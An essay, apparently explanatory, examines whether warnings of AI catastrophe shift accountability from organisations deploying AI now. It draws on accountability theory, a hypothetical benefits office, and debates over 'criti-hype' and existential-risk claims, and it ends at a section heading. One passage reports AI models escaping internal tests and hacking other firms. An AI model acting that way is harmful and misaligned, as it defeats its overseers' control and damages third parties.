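# Does talk of AI's future shift accountability away from those who deploy it now?

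## What does it mean to shift accountability by talking about AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people would otherwise use their own judgment. Organisations already use it to read scans, score job applicants and guess which benefit claims are fraudulent. The people who build and buy it also talk a great deal about what it will become. Some promise cures and abundance. Others, including people who run AI companies, warn that a future "superintelligence", a system more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, could escape control and kill or disempower humanity. Critics hold that this talk, whether or not it is true, spares companies and governments hard questions about the systems they already run. Their opponents answer that the warnings may well be correct, and that a public which sees AI as dangerous will want more rules now.

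A developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and a deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A company that runs its own chatbot is both. Present harms are the damage that systems already in use do, such as wrongful denials of benefits, discrimination or dangerous advice. Hype means claims, whether hopeful or fearful, that go beyond the evidence about what AI can do or soon will do. Warnings of catastrophe are public claims that future AI could kill, disempower or permanently harm humanity; academic writers also call them existential risk narratives. Such a warning is hype only if it goes beyond the evidence. The two sides disagree about whether these warnings do, so it would be unfair to use the terms interchangeably.

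### An actor, a forum and a duty to explain

"Accountability" is used loosely in politics. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens compared it to a dustbin of good intentions and proposed a narrower meaning, which many writers on algorithms have since adopted. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or even a journalist. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a ruined career, though the definition requires only that consequences be possible.

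This definition excludes much of what people call accountability. Publishing data doesn't count, because no particular body has to examine it. Neither does a speech to the general public, because the speaker can say what he likes and leave. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, and his definition fits a ministry better than a company. He leaves open whether clients and interest groups count as a forum, since they often have no power to judge or sanction.

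Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that actors answer for what they have already done. Nobody can yet answer in this way for a catastrophe that has not happened. A minister who talks about superintelligence may be making policy, but he is not accounting for anything his department did. Bovens admits that the line between accountability and policymaking is thin. Officials who expect questions later tend to behave better now, and a parliament can make a minister defend a position before he takes it to Brussels. Similarly, a law against future catastrophe could require a developer to explain how it tested a system last month. Talk about the future is therefore not itself accountability, but it may lead to some in the present.

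Accountability is different from causal responsibility, moral blame and legal liability, though they are easily confused. Causal responsibility concerns only what brought the harm about, so even a frayed cable can have it. Moral blame requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most analyses share: the person's action helped to cause the outcome, she could have known what might follow, and she chose freely. Legal liability is, roughly, the duty to pay. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the liable party, who steps forward to compensate, from the accountable party, who steps forward to answer. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays even if nobody has shown that it did anything wrong. In practice, accountability can be present or absent regardless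 of the others. A firm may settle a lawsuit without ever explaining itself, and the head of an agency may have to explain an error that she neither made nor could have foreseen.

### Four claims and one benefits office

Suppose a benefits office that pays housing support buys a program from a software company. The program scores each household on how likely it is to be receiving too much, and the office stops payments to households above a certain score. A few thousand households lose their support, many of them wrongly, and get a letter about an "automated review". In the same month, the minister responsible gives a speech saying that superintelligence is a few years away, that it may be the most dangerous thing humans ever build, and that the country must prepare. In this example, the office is the deployer, the software company is the developer, and the wrongly stopped payments are the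 present harm.

Critics who say the speech helped the office escape accountability may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The distraction claim is that warnings of catastrophe draw attention, money or law away from present harms. Suppose the parliamentary committee that oversees the office has one afternoon a month for technology. After the speech, it spends the afternoon on superintelligence and never discusses the stopped payments. The office still owes an explanation, but the committee has not asked for one. To establish the claim, one would have to show that present harms got less of these resources than they would have without the warnings. Numerous newspaper articles about extinction do not show this. The lost afternoon does not show it either, since the committee might otherwise have spent it on broadband. If public concern about catastrophe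 and concern about present harms rise together, that is evidence against the claim about attention, though the claim could still hold for a research budget of fixed size.

Now suppose that the committee does take up the matter, and the head of the office tells it that the AI made the decisions. According to the blame-shifting claim, describing AI as an independent actor moves blame away from the people and organisations that chose to use it. The forum is now asking questions, but it no longer has an actor to answer them, and a program cannot fill that role. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a "proxy actor" in order to audit the reasons it generates, but only as a method, and it accepts that AI systems lack the legal personhood to be real actors. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Courts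 can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach, and the paper proposes that they might one day sanction some AI agents in a similar way. However, the proposal best suits agents with no traceable owner, and the benefits office that used this AI can be traced.

An experiment can test part of the claim that talking about AI shifts blame. Researchers could give two groups the same facts, tell one that "the AI decided" and the other that "the office used a program", and measure whether the first group blames the office less. The experiment would not show whether judges and members of parliament react as the volunteers did, or whether lower blame ratings on a questionnaire help anyone avoid a penalty.

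The authority claim is that warnings of catastrophe give AI companies undue influence over the rules that bind them. The minister might, for example, set up a council on superintelligence and fill it with developers, on the ground that nobody else understands the subject. The council also drafts the standard for software in public offices, and the standard lets the company that sold the scoring program certify its own accuracy. The committee then has to judge the office by the company's own measure. For the claim to be true, the warnings must have given the companies influence they would not otherwise have had, and the rules must be weaker as a result. That is hard to prove, since firms in most industries lobby and get meetings without warning of catastrophe. Some of the companies' influence may also be proper, because they know things about their systems that officials do not.

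Finally, the consent claim is that presenting AI as inevitable or all-powerful gets people to accept decisions that someone would otherwise have to justify. The minister adds that automation is coming whether anyone likes it or not. Claimants conclude that appealing is pointless, and the committee concludes that the office had no choice. Nobody asks why the office stopped payments before checking the files rather than after. In Bovens's terms, the duty to explain and justify has lapsed because nobody thinks there is a decision to explain. The evidence for this claim would be that people accept a cut when they hear that AI is unstoppable, but object to the same cut when they hear that the office bought some cheap software. A low number of appeals would not be enough, because people also fail to appeal when appeals are slow and they have rent to pay.

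For a household that has lost its money, the result is much the same in each version, which may be why critics so often conflate the claims. But the remedies differ, since more committee time does not fix a standard that the vendor wrote.

Critics who make the consent claim sometimes accuse AI companies of "manufacturing consent". The phrase goes back to *Public Opinion* (1922), in which the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote critically of the "manufacture of consent". Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky adapted it for the title of their 1988 book on the American mass media, which gave it its now familiar sense. They argued that the media produce propaganda without open coercion, through market forces, assumptions that journalists have absorbed and self-censorship. In that sense the accusation does not imply a plot, because the minister may believe every word of his speech, and so may the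 reporters who print it. But it does assume that the public would have objected if it had heard the matter put differently, and that assumption needs evidence.

### The worry before today's AI

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that societies were losing accountability as they handed decisions to computers, and she described four barriers to accountability. She later co-authored a paper with Cooper and others that examines the same barriers in machine learning, software that derives its rules from data. None of the barriers depends on anyone predicting superintelligence.

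The barrier of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is to blame when many people contributed to a harm. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Machine learning involves even more people. One team collects the data, another chooses and trains the model, and the system may depend on a component from a large company that knows nothing about the benefits office. Bovens thinks forums can get around this problem. A court can hold the organisation itself to account, or a parliament can call its head, and leave the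 organisation to work out who did what.

Nissenbaum's second barrier is "bugs". Everyone expects software to contain errors, so people come to treat an error as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Machine learning makes this excuse more convincing. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developer can truthfully say that it is performing exactly as promised. That doesn't give the patient an adequate answer, because people decided that 94 per cent was good enough to use.

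The computer as scapegoat is the blame-shifting claim, some thirty years early. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which certainly plays a part in the death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues observe that developers and commentators who call a system "intelligent" make the mistake easier. They add that a company can also put the blame on the human user, and cite Tesla and the accidents involving its Autopilot. (Dan Davies's "accountability sink", an arrangement in which an organisation attributes a decision to a rule or system so that nobody has to answer for it, is a close relative.)

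"Ownership without liability" describes how the software industry claims strong property rights in its products while its licences disclaim responsibility for what those products do. Cooper and colleagues point to vendors who invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. They also recall that, decades ago, the industry persuaded the US Congress that legal constraints would stifle innovation. This looks a lot like the authority claim, except that the industry won its influence by promising prosperity rather than by warning of disaster.

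The history gives the critics' suspicion some support, since ways of talking about computers helped to shield their owners long before chatbots. It also provides a rival explanation for each of the four claims. The benefits office might avoid questions because its contract forbids disclosure, or because claimants cannot afford lawyers. In that case, it would have avoided them just as easily if the minister had spent the month talking about something else.

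Nissenbaum's barriers mostly hide people who are to blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with some machines nobody may be responsible. Ordinarily, he wrote, the operating manual divides responsibility. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible, because she knew what it would do and chose to run it. If it behaves otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible. This division fails when a machine goes on learning while in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted the failure. If it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they cannot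 control, then nobody is responsible. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He did not think society would give up such machines, so he wanted morality and law to find a way to deal with the gap.

Some reply that the gap is real but tolerable, since bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that what counts as reasonable care with AI is itself in dispute. They also think Matthias described only one gap, in blame, and that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps of this kind well before machines could learn. They add three others. Users may be unable to explain their own decisions, like a doctor who cannot say why the program reached its diagnosis. Engineers may not recognise, or not act on, their duty to prevent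 harm. Citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public agency, which is a failure of accountability in Bovens's sense.

For the benefits office, this failure to explain is the most serious of the four. When an agency automates, discretion passes from a caseworker whom the claimant could at least meet to programmers and data analysts, often at a private firm that isn't accountable to parliament. This can happen even if the program follows simple, fixed rules and uses no machine learning.

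Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. Similarly, a tribunal can ask about the office's choices to buy the scoring program and to stop payments before a caseworker had opened the file, even if nobody could have foreseen that the program would pick out one particular household.

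## Why do critics say that warnings of catastrophe protect AI companies?

Several heads of AI companies say in public that their technology could end human civilisation, whereas tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of what they sold. Critics think the warnings help the AI companies. They combine claims about distraction, blame-shifting and authority, with an emphasis that varies from text to text. Their argument grew out of an essay that was largely about other critics.

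### From criti-hype to moral panic

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, noticed that some critics of technology seemed to get their facts from press releases. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Vinsel called this kind of criticism "criti-hype". The critic accepts a company's inflated account of what its product can do, but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. A blog post, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the word with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray". Anyone who warns that Meta's advertisements control minds is supporting the claim Meta uses to sell them.

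Vinsel was mostly scolding other critics of technology. He returned to the subject in *Start Where the Pain Is* (2024), complaining that academics who denounce the harms of technology prefer to study novelties that hardly anyone uses yet. His idea explains how alarm can work as advertising, but not how it could help a company avoid accountability.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for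 synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that harms from AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

The four authors thus treated criti-hype as an accountability problem. A letter about "powerful digital minds" draws attention to the machine and away from the people who bought and deployed it. Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

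Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of an all-powerful machine sets countries racing to own it, which "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". A government that expects AI to decide which country is strongest will hesitate to slow down its own companies. The editorial also argues that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

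Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued more bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm* (2023) that regulators should be looking at harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Instead, they wrote, corporate laboratories publish "pseudoscientific" reports that direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. As an example of the result, they cited the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments on "the most significant sources of AI risks", which Hanna and Bender called toothless. A voluntary commitment is a poor substitute for accountability in Bovens's sense, because the company chooses what it will answer for and nobody can punish it for falling short.

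The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, made a more careful case two years later. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, something everyone else must plan around, when a society could promote or avoid it. This is close to the consent claim. They also object that a campaign against extinction looks politically neutral, because nobody is in favour of extinction, while a campaign about who pays for a data centre obviously takes sides.

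The critics' most original argument is that a company can spend generously on preventing catastrophe without threatening its business. They reason that profits will continue if AI remains controllable, and will no longer matter if it escapes control and kills everyone. A rule making the company pay for bad medical advice, by contrast, could threaten its business. The argument overlooks what a frightened government might do to the company in the meantime.

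In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, published in November 2026, Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix argue that the panic about AI is an "inverted" moral panic. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1972 account, a moral panic begins when the press exaggerates a minor incident. Politicians and other "moral entrepreneurs" then condemn a group of outsiders, experts propose remedies, and the new controls outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that in the panic about AI, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the moral entrepreneurs, and they condemn an imagined version of the product they are still building. They also give protesters some of the blame, a complaint similar to Vinsel's. They argue that someone who writes "F\*ck AI" on a wall treats chatbots, surveillance cameras and killer robots as one creature with a will of its own, which helps the companies.

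A weakness of the theory is that calling warnings of catastrophe a moral panic assumes they are exaggerated, because a moral panic is by definition out of proportion to the danger. Luccioni and LaCroix collect alarming headlines that show the alarm exists, but they don't measure whether it made anyone less accountable.

### Does the argument need AI to be weak?

Some of the 2023 texts relied on the judgement that the technology was weak. Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give stock answers when shaken, and denied that chatbots could reason. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023) likened ChatGPT to a phone's autocorrect and found little evidence that AI was approaching "nonhuman minds", though it admired how a chatbot wrote working code in seconds. On this reasoning, if the systems were so weak, fear of them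 had to be either confused or commercially motivated, and little further argument was needed.

The comparison to a Magic 8 Ball is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes how models from both companies escaped internal tests and hacked other firms. Whether such systems understand anything in the philosophical sense makes little difference to the firms they hacked. Their current abilities don't prove that a future system will kill everyone, but critics can no longer treat the warnings as obvious fantasy and infer a commercial motive from that.

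The accountability argument doesn't depend on the old premise that AI is less capable than companies claim. The imaginary benefits office owes the same explanation whether its program was crude or brilliant. If anything, a company that releases a powerful system has more to explain than one that releases a weak one. AlgorithmWatch had dropped the premise by 2025, since Loi and colleagues argue that highly capable models urgently need governing. Luccioni and LaCroix keep part of it when they write of executives who exaggerate what their products can do, and this part of their case has become harder to defend.

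### What a company gains from alarm

Put together, these texts contain a story about incentives, in which each gain for the company leads to the next.

Critics argue that the warnings work as advertising, because telling investors that a product might destroy civilisation also tells them that it is very powerful. Luccioni and LaCroix describe alarm as "sophisticated marketing hype" for this reason. Companies also risk little by giving the warning, because it concerns a future model and customers can't hold the current one to it. Still, it may put off some buyers, such as a hospital choosing software for its wards.

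Alarm then makes the company an indispensable expert. Officials who fear a catastrophe want advice from people who understand the most advanced models, and many of those people work for the companies that build them. Academic ethicists complain in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that industry leaders are monopolising the discussion. Whom officials should consult depends on the subject. A developer's chief scientist is an obvious person to ask about containing a superintelligence, but if several thousand households lost their housing support, a welfare lawyer and the households themselves would know more about why.

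Finally, the expert favours rules for future models over duties for current products. Such rules might require a licence to train very large models, or apply only above some threshold of computing power. A developer can support them without having to change its existing chatbot, which falls below the threshold. Luccioni and LaCroix add that licences and costly paperwork may keep smaller competitors out of the market.

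The two complaints about rules conflict, however. A licence that every developer needs favours the rich ones, while a high computing threshold burdens the largest developers and exempts everybody else. Luccioni and LaCroix concede that the effect depends on the design. Whether a law against catastrophe protects a company that supported it therefore depends on whom the law burdens, and on whether the company would otherwise have faced a stricter duty for what it already sells.

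The rules that companies write for themselves show the preference more directly. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that Anthropic's safety policy has, since its first version, focused too much on catastrophes and too little on harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If a company chooses which danger the public judges it on, it can meet its own standard and still have an unreliable chatbot.

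New Lines acknowledges that Musk and other wealthy people who warn of an AI apocalypse may believe what they say. A sincere executive would face the same incentives as a cynical one, and perhaps stronger ones, because sincerity makes him more convincing.

### Four alleged effects

The fullest attempt to test the argument comes from seven philosophers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, thought that critics had mostly made their case in newspapers and blogs, so they rebuilt it with numbered premises:

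1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

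The argument concludes that talk of existential risk distracts from those harms. This follows from its two premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of them. Swoboda and colleagues dispute both. They ask whether each alleged effect exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would distract anyone if they had.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear caused the increase. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and worried other people at the same time. More money could also pay for work on present harms.

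Swoboda and colleagues accept that AI executives are prominent, but they point out that the executives who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction did so alongside academics, politicians and others with no company to protect. Tobacco and energy firms have also dominated policy, and they did so while minimising risk. Swoboda and colleagues therefore attribute AI executives' influence to money and position. They grant that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they regard it as normal behaviour for a business.

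Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence that companies don't steer discussion towards the future. They mention Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite OpenAI employees who complained to the US securities regulator that the company's contracts stopped them from reporting safety risks. They take this to mean that OpenAI was restricting discussion of every kind of harm. But a company can talk freely about extinction in general and still stop its staff from telling a regulator about a particular product, so a critic might well use the same example to argue that companies do steer discussion towards the future.

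As for politicians, Swoboda and colleagues point to laws on deepfakes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed in the same month that he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. His stated reasons for the veto included the burden on AI companies, so it isn't much comfort to anybody who fears their influence. (Whether the wider record of legislation fits the distraction claim is a question for data rather than for two examples.)

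They argue that the second premise fails because attention is not always zero-sum. Some figures collected by the researcher Erich Grunewald suggest that worry about extinction may lead people to think about other risks. Yet the paper concedes that the warnings could cause "some" distraction. Cleaning racist text out of training data, for instance, might be a high priority for someone worried about present harms but a low one for someone worried about extinction. The paper finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, but this concession leaves room for a modest version of it.

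One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That is a reason to check the examples carefully, but not to think them wrong.

It is fair to ask Nature's editors for proof of causation, because they did say that doomsday talk encourages investment. It is less fair to ask it of critics who say only that companies use the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues themselves describe one such critic, the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that technology companies use talk of existential risk to look safety-minded and deflect attention from the harm they do. Companies could use the warnings this way even if other people started them and the risk is real.

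Critics still need evidence that warnings of catastrophe have helped AI companies escape accountability. They would need a case in which a company warned about the future, someone with power over it relented, and they would probably not have relented otherwise. Two drafts of a law, one from before a meeting with the company and one from after, would be good evidence. Without such evidence, critics may still fairly blame an executive for trying. If a parliamentary committee asks him about wrongly stopped benefits and he talks about superintelligence, he has behaved badly even if the committee recognizes the evasion.

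### True warnings from interested speakers

Even if every step of the incentive argument is correct, it doesn't settle whether AI will kill anyone. A house may have dry rot even if the surveyor who reports it owns a share in the firm that treats it. The sensible response is to consult experts with no stake in the AI companies, and some of them, including leading academic researchers, share the worry. The philosopher Huw Price, who had answered the *Nature* editorial with the historian Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), accused the journal's editors of impugning scientists' motives when they lacked the expertise to dismiss their concerns.

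An AI company's warning can be true even if the company benefits from giving it, but the company still has to answer for the systems it has already deployed. Similarly, a surveyor who correctly warns of rot in one house still has to explain why the last roof he approved fell in.

A different reply is that the supposed strategy would be a very bad one, because people who believe that a company's product may kill them have an excellent reason to shut the company down. Swoboda and colleagues call it risky because it would probably bring more regulation now. Critics have used the same reasoning to test whether the executives who signed the extinction statement were sincere. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if they believed current systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should close their data centres at once and hand everything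 over to governments. None did, and Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause either.

Failing the test doesn't prove insincerity. An executive may think that if he stops, a less careful rival will get there first. He could be right, though the belief is also very convenient for him. Some people inside the companies have acted more directly on their fears. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026).

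Governments have also intervened. Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and days later the US government ordered restrictions on it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* (2026). The Center's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and also limited access to a new OpenAI model. This counts against AlgorithmWatch's point about profits, because concern about powerful AI can interrupt sales. But the interruption was short, and it is uncertain whether the companies' own warnings contributed to it, since officials might have worried about such capable models anyway.

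In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Price makes a third case for listening to the warnings, which holds even if catastrophe is unlikely. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100.

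Price suggests comparing AI with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could cause human extinction. Even a one-in-ten-million risk of killing all eight billion people equates to 800 expected deaths, and a 1-in-100 risk equates to 80 million.

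Loi and colleagues distrust this kind of multiplication because the probabilities come from expert opinion, not from counting accidents, and because multiplying them by the whole of humanity, or by all future generations, makes any present injustice look small. Price answers that the shuttle's engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that decisions about risk nearly always use rough numbers. He also considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities of enormous losses count, anyone can forbid anything by inventing a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities AI researchers give are far from tiny.

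Price is right that a risk does not have to be likely to deserve serious attention, and Nature's editors needed more than a suspicion about motives to dismiss it. But his principle is about which risks people should take seriously, whereas accountability is about who has to answer for what they did. The family that lost its housing support is owed an explanation, however large some other risk may be. Price would probably agree, since he wants one community to work on short-term and long-term risks together. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise thought that people worried about catastrophe should talk about present harms too.

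His principle also poses a problem for the companies, because if it takes very little to justify taking the danger seriously, they should need a very strong case for building the technology that poses it.

### A safety movement against a safety company

By the end of 2026, many of the people most worried about catastrophe had reached the same conclusion about Anthropic. Its founders built the company around the fear that AI could end humanity, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes its bitter split from the safety movement that helped create it. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center had also organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Hanna and Bender took as an example of industry hype.

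The signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They say it warns about AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's more detailed charges. The Center says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it, that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

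The list of signatories would have been hard to imagine in 2023. It includes Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fears extinction more than most. Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movement to which both belong, also signed, as did Huw Price, Humane Intelligence founder Rumman Chowdhury, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

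The statement makes it hard to argue that fear of catastrophe in itself protects AI companies, because people who hold that fear are using it against a developer. They also complain about things Anthropic has already done, such as changing a policy and lobbying against bills, which a forum could ask the company to justify today. The safety movement is now making almost the same argument about incentives as the critics. If the Center is right about what Anthropic told investors, the company has been presenting the same prospect as both a danger and a selling point.

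The share sale does not show whether this worked, because although Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, investors may have bought shares because of its revenue. In June, the company had called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI, which a purely cynical company would have little reason to do. However, asking for a pause that binds everyone is a smaller sacrifice than pausing alone.

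The statement cannot force Anthropic to answer, though it may prompt a regulator, a court or a shareholder to ask for an answer. It also focuses mostly on future harms. The signatories want Anthropic to answer for racing towards self-improving AI, breaking its pledges and lobbying. Their charges do not include the ordinary chatbot errors that Khlaaf complained about.

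## How do bureaucracies hide who made a decision, and is AI similar?

Organisations avoided awkward questions about their decisions long before they used computers. Staff at benefits offices have often ended conversations by saying "those are the rules", much as they now say "the system won't let me". Several writers think the two excuses are the same, and that AI is a new kind of bureaucracy. If they are right, warnings about superintelligence may affect accountability less than the ordinary habits of large offices do.

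### Rules that ignore persons

Max Weber's *Bureaucracy*, published soon after the German sociologist died in 1920, describes how a modern office works. Officials have specialist training and fixed areas of authority. They work from written files and apply general rules, which their agency sets instead of issuing a new command for each case. Weber contrasts this with older forms of rule, in which a prince settled everything by granting privileges and favours. Bureaucracy, he writes, develops "the more perfectly, the more it is 'dehumanized'", meaning that officials keep love, hatred and all other incalculable feelings out of their work.

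An official who ignores personal circumstances can't favour his relatives, but he also can't take into account that your payslip is missing because your employer went bankrupt last week.

In *Reflections on Violence*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) calls bureaucracy "the rule by Nobody", a system of offices so intricate that no one in it is responsible. She argues that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, then rule by Nobody is the worst tyranny, because citizens cannot find anyone to ask for an account. In an excerpt in The New York Review of Books, she calls this "a tyranny without a tyrant" and suggests that it makes violence more attractive, since people have nobody left to argue with.

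The historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation of why experts would give up their own judgement in favour of a rule in *Trust in Numbers*, his 1995 book about accountants, actuaries and engineers. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview that touches on the book, Porter and Florin discuss professionals who would have preferred to make adjustments and exceptions, as doctors did, but were not trusted to do so by sceptical outsiders. They therefore committed themselves to calculations that were supposed to give the same result whoever did them. An engineer who relies on his own expertise to argue that a canal is worth building invites questions about who is paying him, whereas one with a cost-benefit ratio can point to that instead.

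Porter's history complicates calls for more accountability, because outsiders' demands for it helped produce the rigid rules. A benefits office that expects hostile questions from a parliamentary committee has a good reason to buy a scoring program, because a score of 0.82 is easier to defend than a caseworker's hunch, even if the hunches are right more often. But Porter warns against idealising a welfare system in which a few officials decide who is needy, because they may respond to the suffering of people close to them and neglect people who seem different. He says that rules that bind everyone enforce "a kind of equality".

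### The passenger at the gate

The economist Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, introduced the idea of the accountability sink in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In a Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he says the result is a decision that no identifiable human being owns.

*Accountability sinks*, by 250bpm, quotes an example from Davies in which an airline gives a passenger's seat to somebody with more frequent-flyer points. The passenger complains to the gate attendant, who can't help because her job is to apply a policy that someone more senior chose. He asks to speak to that person and learns that company policy does not allow it. He wants to be angry, but the only person he can speak to did not make the decision. Davies remarks that bad people shout at the attendant anyway, while good people walk away furious.

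The passenger's complaint never reaches head office, so the managers see flights leaving full and keep the policy. Davies writes, in a line quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, that for a sink to function, "it has to break a link". The views of the person affected by a decision must have no effect on how the system runs. If the airline counted complaints and changed the policy when there were too many, there would be no sink, even though the attendant would be just as powerless and the passenger would still miss his flight.

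Davies does not think that organisations can do without impersonal rules, because a modern economy is too complicated for individuals to take every decision personally, and nobody wants a judge to ignore the written law and follow his own whims. He told Salon that he had planned a book about how terrible managers were, until "an attack of intellectual honesty" delayed him by about a year. Nehrlich (2024), in *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies*, describes a protocol that preserves accountability in Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

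Davies mainly wants to repair this feedback link, and thinks people might mind the loss of personal responsibility less if somebody listened to them. That may be true of passengers, but people can be listened to without getting an explanation. The benefits office could repair the link by running an excellent complaints line and restoring every wrongly stopped payment, yet never explain why it had stopped them.

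### Crumple zones, laundering and consultants

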